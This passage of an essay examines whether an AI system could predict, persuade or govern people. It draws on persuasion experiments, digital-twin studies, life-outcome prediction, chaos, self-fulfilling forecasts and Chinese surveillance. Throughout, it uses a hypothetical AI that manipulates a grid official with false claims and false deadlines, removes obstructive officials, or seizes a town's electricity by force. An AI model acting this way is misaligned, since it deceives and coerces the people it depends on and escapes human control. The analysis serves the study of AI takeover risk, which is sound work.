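Knowledge of the subject may offer a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The official knows far more about grid connections than most survey participants know about the policies they discuss. Distrust may also offer some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when trying to correct people's misconceptions about economics if they saw it as politically biased. Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make the message less persuasive, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

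None of these trials tried to get someone to act against her serious interests, and researchers can't ethically do much of this. Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they invented the investment funds and the supplements, and participants believed they were risking at most a few pounds. Giving £1 to charity isn't against most people's interests either. The official, by contrast, might lose her job if she approved an unsafe connection.

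The official would also have more time to check the AI's claims than the participants did. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 experiments, about 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate. People who had just read them on a screen rarely noticed the errors, but the official could spend a week checking the file. Finding even a few false claims would give her a good reason to refuse.

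## How far can people be predicted?

An AI system would benefit from being able to predict how the grid official will respond to each message it could send her. The persuasion trials don't show how well a system could do this, because they mostly measured average effects across people. Other researchers have tested whether computers can predict how particular people will answer questions, what they will choose or how their lives will turn out. The same result can look impressive or poor depending on what it is compared with.

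### Two ways to score a prediction

In an invented example, a model correctly predicts 75% of people's answers to a survey. When the same people retake the survey two weeks later, they repeat 82% of their answers, which is their test-retest consistency. Normalized accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by this consistency, so here it is 75 / 82, or 0.91. Someone who knew nothing about these people might still get 63% right by always choosing the most common answer, for a normalized accuracy of 0.77, so a score of 0.91 shouldn't be read as near-complete knowledge of them.

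*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* proposes a measure that gives no credit for the naive guess:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

If we treat the retest as the best possible prediction, the three errors are 37%, 25% and 18%. The model's completeness is (37 − 25) / (37 − 18), or only 0.63.

The retest match rate is a rough estimate of the best possible prediction accuracy. Suppose a woman says yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but always predicting yes will be right 80% of the time. A very good model could therefore beat the retest. People may also remember their first answers and repeat them, which would inflate the match rate.

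*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* uses the irreducible error for a given set of facts as its standard, instead of the retest. The researchers estimate this error by grouping cases with identical facts and finding the best single prediction for each group. By this standard, a well-known theory of risky choice was 95% complete at predicting how people value gambles. For predicting how people imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, the best theory they tested was 24% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other laboratory problems on which economic theories are nearly complete.

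A complete theory can still make large errors. The theory of gambles had a mean squared error of 67, so its predictions were typically off by about eight units of money. It used only facts about the gamble, but people value the same gamble differently. Adding facts about each person would reduce the irreducible error, as the promotions did for the hundred officials, and the same theory would then look less complete.

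### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. A system with a good twin of the official could test messages on it before sending one.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, once at the start and again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, the participants' AI twins run on Claude Opus 5.5, so an outdated model doesn't explain their mistakes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first, using the most common answer as the naive guess and the retest as the ceiling.

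| Source of the prediction | Correct | Normalized accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
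| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

A twin given only someone's age, sex, race and politics has a respectable normalized accuracy, but it hardly improves on giving everyone the same answer. Adding the interviews improved the predictions substantially. They contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the twin could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work. Twins given a random fifth of the interview still got 67.1% right, which means that much of this information was repeated or easy to find.

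The twins did much worse when the participants played five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. They behaved too much like people who care only about their earnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when the participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Two hours of conversation about someone's life therefore didn't help predict what she would do when she had something to lose, as the official does.

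*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions. On tasks kept out of the twins' data, the twins scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random answers and 81.7% for the people's own retest answers. Their normalized accuracy was therefore 0.88, and their completeness was 0.56 even with random answers as the naive guess. Many of the twins' mistakes were more sensible than the people's own answers. When asked about a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did.

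Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods, and scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's own. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Twins given everything the person had told the researchers averaged 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

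The full data did help the twins rank people, raising the correlation between their answers and the people's from 0.15 with demographics to 0.20. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full-data twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full-data twins show who feels less in control. This could help a system choose which of twenty officials to approach. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, and Peng and colleagues got no better results overall from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

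Park and colleagues' results look much better, probably in part because their questions were closer to the information the twins had been given. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also reports good results for twins built from a German household survey and tested on other questions from that survey. The best correlation was 0.59, and adding more data brought smaller and smaller gains. Similarly, a system with years of the official's decisions on routine files might predict her decision on the next one well but learn little about how she would respond to an approach nobody had tried on her.

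### Right on average, wrong about the individual

LLM digital twins, which simulate individual people, can be right about how a group responds on average while being almost useless for predicting how its members differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked for this pattern in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. In one experiment, people were more willing to take a risk when a choice was worded in terms of losses than when the same choice was worded in terms of gains. The change in wording moved people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, which is fairly close. But among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's actual willingness to take risks was only 0.003.

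The median of these correlations across the experiments was 0.028. Noise in people's answers may explain some of the weakness. If someone's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.5, even a perfect prediction of her usual answer would correlate at only about 0.7 with her answers on either occasion. But that much noise can't explain correlations near zero on most of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tried an easier case, where a person's party obviously matters: Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party saw them. The researchers used newer models, but the best average correlation, from GPT-5.4, was only 0.22. In all three model families they compared, the newer model came closer to people's average answers, but its predictions of individual differences improved in two families and got slightly worse in the third.

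Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar gap with other models. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 average effects, while most of the other models reproduced five to seven. But for all the models, the correlations with individual people's answers were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Such twins could help a system that needs to predict how most of a crowd will respond, but not one that needs to predict how a particular person will, such as the grid official.

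### A model trained on ten million choices

The twins run mostly on general-purpose chatbots, which developers train to be helpful rather than to behave like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses a large collection of psychology experiments to compare models before and after this training. It finds that the training consistently makes them worse at predicting human behaviour, and that giving a model information about a participant doesn't improve its predictions of that individual.

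Another approach is to train a model directly on human choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3.1 70B and data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers wrote out every experiment as text, including what each person saw and chose. They kept a tenth of the participants out of training and measured the probability that the resulting model, Centaur, assigned to their choices. The typical probability was about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur predicted choices better in all but one of the experiments they compared.

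Centaur's predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the experiments. It was trained on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it predicted people's choices well in a version about magic carpets. It also did well when a choice between two options became a choice between three. It predicted people's answers to logic questions better than the original Llama did, although its training included no experiments on logical reasoning.

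*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) argues that such scores hide a weakness. When Centaur predicts someone's fiftieth choice, it is given the other 49. If he has chosen the left-hand slot machine nine times in a row, "left again" is a good guess even without knowing why he chose it. A harder test is to have Centaur play the whole game itself, so that it continues from its own earlier choices instead of a person's. Binz and colleagues had tried this in three experiments and found the results humanlike, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* finds that Centaur's behaviour departs systematically from people's.

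Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects to the larger claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. He thinks it leads towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. The objection is serious for a psychologist, but a persuader may not care why a prediction works. The problem with long simulations matters more to them, because a plan for winning over the official in a month depends on a series of her reactions. A system that waits for each reply before writing again needs to predict only the next one, which is what Centaur does best.

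Even then, it would have to predict her response to messages unlike anything in the record. Centaur was trained on data from volunteers in experiments, whose jobs were not at stake. When Peng and colleagues used it to build digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because it is based on an older model or because the study's questions differed so much from its training data.

### Predicting a life

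Surveys and games last minutes, but the Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction over years. It included the attempt to predict teenagers' school grades that Lundberg and colleagues examined. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the challenge's results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams of researchers data on thousands of American families from a child's birth to the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job.

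The organizers scored each entry by how much it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reduced it by about 20% for grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay for food or rent, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. The organizers also made a simple model that used four facts, three about the mother and one about how the family was doing on a similar measure when the child was nine. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning and thousands of facts, were only slightly better. The teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whatever method they used.

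Lundberg and colleagues later carried out interviews that suggest several reasons, such as a helpful neighbour the survey had missed and a death that happened after the last data were collected. Another reason was that there were too few families, which larger records can help with. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Germans Savcisens and colleagues used Danish government records covering about six million people. They treated each life as a kind of text, with diagnoses, jobs and changes of address as the words, and trained a model similar to a language model on it. In a test sample of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, the model identified who had died with about 78% accuracy, which was better than the other methods they tried.

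This is a large gain over the 50% expected from a naive guess, though nobody knows how close it is to the best possible accuracy. It is also weak evidence about motives, because people don't usually decide to die and illness shows up in medical records. The failure of the Fragile Families models is limited evidence that people are hard to predict, because a system trying to get an official's signature next week doesn't have to know where the official will be in six years.

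### Chaos and the value of foresight

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that better foresight brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. The world is partly chaotic, so tiny differences in the present grow into large ones later. They conclude that an AI pursuing its own long-term plan might have little advantage over people who use AI tools for short-term tasks.

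More precise measurement would bring diminishing returns. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the present then gives a forecaster only 6.6 more days before the error reaches the same size, so a thousandfold improvement gives her about 20. Weather forecasts behave roughly this way. Nobody has measured a similar doubling time for office politics, but the outcome of a plan that depends on who gets promoted, who falls ill and who loses an election can probably be predicted only a limited time ahead too.

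Chaos hinders a system much less if it can observe and adjust, as the expert pinball player does. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold some chaotic systems on a chosen path. The nudges can be small because chaos amplifies them. Likewise, if the official's manager resigned, a persuader could drop a plan that relied on that manager and start again with the successor.

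This works only if the system detects the error and can act before it grows too large. It might work with an official who replies every day, but not with a committee that meets once a year and makes final decisions. It also doesn't fully answer Barak and Edelman, because people can correct their course too, and their own AI tools would help them. Their argument is therefore stronger as a claim about the size of a system's advantage over its opponents than as a claim that it couldn't steer anyone.

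### Defying a prediction

People, unlike the weather, can find out what someone has predicted and react to it. The philosopher Michael Scriven used this in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. A man whose main wish is to prove the predictor wrong will turn right if the predictor announces that he will turn left. Scriven thought that keeping the prediction secret doesn't solve the problem, because the man might have the same data and theories as the predictor. He could then work out the prediction himself and do the opposite.

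David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the man will do, including the man's own calculation, while the man has to work out everything the predictor does. Each may be able to finish if he has enough time compared with the other, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough time at once. So Scriven has shown at most that a predictor can't succeed against someone who can reproduce its whole calculation in time, not that every predictor must fail.

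The official is very unlikely to be able to reproduce the calculations of a system much more capable than she is, and the system has no reason to show them to her. If she always did the opposite of what it predicted, it could easily steer her by announcing that she was going to refuse. Tossing a coin would be a better defence against prediction, but it would give the system a 50% chance of getting her signature, which might be more than it had before.

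### Forecasts that people react to

Crowds react to forecasts too, but a public forecast can still come true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed how in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Suppose an office publishes a forecast of the share of applicants who will file in the last week before a deadline. The higher the forecast, the more people file early to avoid the queue. If the actual share is, say, 80% minus half the forecast, then a forecast of 80% leads to an actual share of 40%, but a forecast of 53.3% comes true.

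Such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. Scriven's contrary man breaks the second condition because he jumps from one choice to the other. A large crowd usually comes closer to meeting it, because a small change in the forecast changes the minds of only a few people.

A system can sometimes find the self-consistent forecast by trial and error, without knowing in advance how people will react. Suppose the office forecasts 80% in the first year, sees 40%, and uses each year's result as the next year's forecast. The results go from 40% to 60%, 50%, 55% and 52.5%, and settle at 53.3%. They settle because each point of change in the forecast changes the result by only half a point. If it changed the result by 1.25 points, the errors would grow each year. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo,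 Tijana Zrnic and colleagues proved more generally that when predictions change what they predict, repeated retraining settles down if people's reactions are weak enough.

The same example shows that a forecaster can use people's reactions to influence them. If the office wants only 40% of people to file in the last week, it can publish the false forecast of 80%. A system whose goal is to influence what people do, rather than to predict it accurately, might therefore benefit from people's reactions to its predictions. It would lose this influence if people noticed that the forecasts were always wrong and stopped believing them.

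The economist Robert Lucas described a related problem, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments were using patterns in past data to choose new policies. Lucas argued that many of these patterns existed because of what people expected under the old policies, so a new policy could destroy them. In the best-known example, higher inflation had gone together with lower unemployment, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by tolerating inflation. But once people expect higher inflation, they take it into account when they set wages and prices, and the extra jobs tend to disappear.

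Lucas's critique applies directly to influence learned from records. A system might find that officials approve files faster when the covering letter mentions a deadline, perhaps because such letters have been rare and the deadlines real. If the system then mentions a deadline in every letter, officials will learn to ignore it. Lucas's remedy was to model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what they can do. This amounts to using a causal theory of mind instead of an associative one.

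A system that keeps measuring its results can detect that approvals are slowing down and try something else, which is easier than working out why the old letters stopped working. This succeeds only if the system finds new methods faster than officials learn to see through them, and if its failures set it back little. Neither condition holds if an official who spots a false deadline warns the rest of her office.

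## Does governing people require knowing what they want?

Governing may take less understanding of any one person than persuasion does, because a ruler has options that a persuader lacks. If an AI relies on persuasion, an official can stop it by warning her colleagues about its false deadlines, but an AI that governed could dismiss her and appoint someone more obedient. How much understanding governing takes depends on the task. Any ruler has to get people to obey, allocate resources such as food, labour and electricity, and notice a coming revolt in time to stop it. No AI system has governed a country, so the evidence comes from human governments, mainly China's.

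### Obedience

Suppose a ruler bans protests. Someone who weighs up the risk will stay at home if

p × F > b

where p is the chance that the police identify her, F is how much the punishment would hurt her, and b is how much protesting is worth to her. The ruler can't see b, which depends on why she is angry and how much she cares. But if F is 1,000 units, raising p from 1% to 50% deters everyone whose b is below 500, instead of only those below 10. He doesn't have to find out what anyone is angry about. He only has to assume that nearly everyone dislikes prison.

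Physically preventing a protest takes even less knowledge. In 2022, customers of some rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan wanted to travel to a protest about their money. During the pandemic, people in China needed a health code, a phone pass that turned red to keep possible covid cases at home. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). The officials knew what the customers wanted, but the red codes would have worked just as well without that knowledge.

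In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces protest in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One contract was for a system covering at least 30 million people. Police bought more of this technology in the three months after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead, because the technology could appear to cause the unrest that led police to buy it.

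The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affected whether it also broke out in a given prefecture, an administrative area below the province. They checked whether the weather had less effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount bought reduced the effect of weather that favoured protest by about a quarter. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which makes it less likely that the result arose just because better-run places bought more AI.

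The true reduction from facial recognition alone could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, and their result doesn't show that anyone became less angry. But if they are right, the police can reduce protest with a tool that matches faces to names and contains no information about motives.

Predicting who will rebel is much harder than identifying people who have already protested. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right about 99% of people, it will flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. They say no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That seems too strong, because a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms. But such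 a system would have to distinguish people who will act from people who only grumble, and knowing their motives would help. A ruler willing to harm innocent people could instead use the less accurate system and restrict everyone it flags.

A ruler can also exaggerate how much the state sees. A protester's decision depends on how likely she thinks she is to be caught, so people who think the state sees everything will obey even where it sees nothing. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a bluff and expect it to fail once people have seen the system make enough mistakes.

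Punishment works best when the ruler can see whether people have done what he wants. He can see whether an official who handles grid connections has signed a form, but not whether she considered it carefully. If she is frightened enough, she may approve every connection, including ones that would overload the grid. He needs some of her knowledge to identify those.

### Who should get the electricity

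Suppose a town has too little electricity for its hospital, bakery and data centre to all run at full power during the day. A planner asks each how urgently it needs the power, and all three say it is essential. The baker could do most of her baking at night, but the planner doesn't ask about that, and the baker has never considered it because daytime power has always been cheap. If the midday price doubled, she would soon think of baking at night.

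The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the facts about people's wants and the available resources are scattered among millions of people, who know about things like half-empty ships and machines that aren't in full use. Hayek granted that if one mind had all these facts, finding the best use of the resources would be a mathematical problem. But statistics leave out much of this knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it costs more, not whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin.

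Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. A shopkeeper may sense which customers would pay more without being able to say how she knows. The economist James Buchanan went further in 1982, arguing that people's preferences partly take shape as they choose. If so, the baker decides what daytime baking is worth to her only when she faces the higher price, and even a perfect record of her earlier thoughts wouldn't contain the answer.

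Hayek was replying to the economist Oskar Lange, who defended a form of socialism in which planners would set prices and adjust them by trial and error. In 1967 Lange added that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second. This doesn't answer Hayek, because somebody still has to supply the numbers for the equations. A newer reply is that modern data can supply them. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell recounts the historian Yuval Harari's argument that concentrating all information in one place, which held dictatorships back in the 20th century, might become their decisive advantage in the 21st.

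A government that could see every purchase, delivery and electricity meter would know much more than the planners of Hayek's time. A meter would show when the baker runs her ovens, and an AI system could suggest that she bake at night. But people have reasons to distort data that affect them. *Juking the Stats*, a study of Chinese economic statistics, notes that governments can use such figures to monitor lower-level officials, who then have a motive to improve the figures instead of the economy. In China, the gap between reported economic growth and growth in electricity use widened in years when local leadership changed. Even with accurate meters, the data centre could run its machines needlessly to keep its share of power if next year's allocation depended on this year's readings.

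Better data would therefore help most with routine needs and least with choices that people haven't yet faced. But a ruler can avoid much of the problem by letting people buy and sell, then taxing them. The baker changes her hours, and the ruler never has to learn why more power is available at midday. This fails when he wants far more of something than people would willingly sell him. An AI system that wanted most of the town's electricity for itself might have to take it by force, and it would then need to know how much it could take before the businesses it relied on stopped working.

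### Revolts that nobody foresaw

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one wants because of social or political pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it makes revolutions hard to foresee. For example, ten people in a town might all want the government gone, but each would protest only after seeing a certain number of others do so.

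| | Protesters each person must see before joining | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Town B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In Town A, one of ten residents protests, but nobody else will join until at least two people are protesting, so he remains alone. Town B is the same except that one woman is braver and will join a single protester. Once she does, a third person joins, then a fourth, until all ten are in the street. A survey would find almost no difference in anger between the towns if people answered honestly, and no anger in either if they hid their views.

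A system that knew everyone's threshold could tell the two towns apart. But a system with an independent 95% chance of being right about each person would have only a 60% chance of being right about all ten. Some mistakes wouldn't matter, but a mistake about the second person would change the whole forecast. If she has never been near a protest, she may not know her own threshold either. Digital twins are often right about a group's average answer, but nobody can tell from the average whether a revolt will spread.

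A ruler can sometimes stop a revolt from spreading without having foreseen it. Because the second person joins only if she knows about the first, he can arrest the first protester quickly or keep other people from hearing about him. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law describes how far such censorship can go. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat said he sent a colleague a private joke about this, but it vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. This is only one user's account, though Law says another user tested the same phrase and got the same result. Software can block such a message by recognising its topic, without understanding why anyone finds it funny.

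Chatbots could make news of a protest easier to hide. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview by Truex, the political scientist Margaret Roberts says many people now get their answers from a handful of AI models, and China can block foreign ones and control its own. But people find ways around filters. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, so there were no forbidden words to detect.

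### What fear does to the data

A ruler who frightens people into obedience gives them a reason to feign support, so the more they fear him, the less he knows about how much support he has. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

Suppose 60% of people support a ruler and say so when asked, and 10% of his opponents falsely claim to support him. A survey would find 64% support. If real support fell to 30%, the survey figure would drop to 37%, which is a clear warning. But if 95% of his opponents lie, the same fall moves the figure only from 98% to 96.5%. Surveying millions more people wouldn't solve this, because a rise in lying from 95% to 97% of opponents would hide almost the whole fall.

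Wintrobe's ruler can respond by paying some supporters so well that they have a real reason to want him to stay. Farrell mentions that authoritarian governments also set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read. These governments want to know what the public thinks without letting people find out how many others agree with them.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued that AI would not free dictators from this problem and could make it worse. Suppose a system trained on distorted reports predicts trouble in one district and sends more police there. The police record more offences because they are looking for them, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. In a democracy, journalists, courts or opposition parties might notice the error, but a dictatorship has fewer people who can safely point it out. Farrell later said these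 were claims about what was plausible, not tested findings.

Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in political science, tested part of the argument. He used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and a Chinese company's model that scores posts for political sensitivity. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger in crises, when people began to say what they had been holding back. Farrell reports that adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

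*The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Roberts (2023), describes how repressive governments can improve their AI with data from democracies, while censorship and propaganda can influence the AI that democracies build. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that found state-controlled Chinese text in AI training data. A system trained on such text might mistake what people in China are allowed to say for what they think, even if its developers never meant to help any government.

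Yang's experiment is good evidence that censorship can weaken a censor's own tools, but he measured how well software recognises forbidden speech, not how well it judges what people want. Current language models have also learned from a much wider range of writing than a filter trained on Weibo posts. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data won't be enough. This may underestimate newer models when the dissent is of a familiar kind, since the posts from Twitter did help. His argument is more convincing for new slogans and for opinions that people keep to themselves. Law adds that coded language on Chinese platforms often differs from political talk elsewhere, and that human censors still judge the ambiguous cases.

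### What people tell a chatbot

People who never discuss politics in public may still tell a chatbot that they have lost their job, can't pay for a parent's treatment or want to emigrate. If a ruler could read millions of these conversations, he might learn what people wouldn't tell an official. Replika's users already confide in it, and long interviews greatly improved Park and colleagues' digital twins. But the interviewees had volunteered for research and had no reason to fear prison for an honest answer.

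People would probably be less candid with a chatbot that reported to the police. Roberts tells Truex that when people know an activity feeds surveillance, they do something else. Jennifer Pan, another political scientist in the interview, once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared, including the practical information she wanted. Users who have seen this happen have good reason to be careful about what they type next.

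A ruler could keep the monitoring secret, but secrecy would limit how he could use it. If the police arrested people for things they had told only a chatbot, others would soon guess how the police knew. He could more safely act on the total number of complaints. If complaints about food prices doubled in one city, he could lower prices there without revealing that he had read anyone's messages. Secret monitoring may therefore be more useful for finding out what a population wants than for punishing particular opponents.

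People might also be unable to avoid the chatbot if they needed it to see a doctor, claim benefits or do their jobs. Even if they never mentioned politics, it would have a record of their debts, illnesses and sleepless nights, and a capable system might infer resentment from these. But to learn which signs go with resentment, it would need examples of people whose real attitudes were known, and repression makes such examples scarce. It would also have the least information about the people who most carefully avoided it, some of whom might be planning a revolt.

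A revolt would be unpredictable even if people were completely honest. A woman might truthfully tell a chatbot that she hates the government but not know whether she would join a crowd of 500 people outside her window.

### Ruling badly without losing power

A ruler who misjudges what people want may govern badly for a long time without losing control. China kept its strict covid rules for nearly three years, until protests broke out in several cities in November 2022. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of them, and it also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as a failure of surveillance, because the system had not prevented mass protest, but the Communist Party gave way on the policy and stayed in power.

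Iran's government survived a much larger failure. It had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the headscarf law, but many women kept defying it. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. They say the government survived through extreme violence, not technology, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The government didn't need to persuade these people or prevent them from protesting, because it had enough armed men willing to shoot them.

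Keeping control can make a ruler's decisions worse. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a mathematical model of how this happens. Repression makes the ruler safer for now, but he would suffer more if he lost power. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and they are more likely to let him make a disastrous mistake. He may stay in power even after such a mistake. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation, led to a famine that killed tens of millions, but he remained in power until he died in 1976.

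Ruling without people's consent can be expensive. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance", or domestic security, in 2019, about 12% more than its official military budget. The figure is uncertain because it is a rival government's estimate of undisclosed spending. AI could reduce such costs. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

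So far, rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. Truex quotes Amodei's warning that human soldiers and police sometimes refuse to be as cruel as a ruler wants, and that autocracies using powerful AI might escape this limit. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) already lists "no human in the loop" as a common feature of AI surveillance and information control. But Law, drawing on leaked documents about the surveillance technology that China exports, describes human analysts reviewing the alerts and deciding what to do about them.

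An AI system with enough machines to guard buildings, arrest people and repair its own hardware could ignore what soldiers and police want. Until it had those machines, it would depend on guards, engineers and officials, such as those who approve grid connections, and it could lose control if it misjudged when they would stop obeying.
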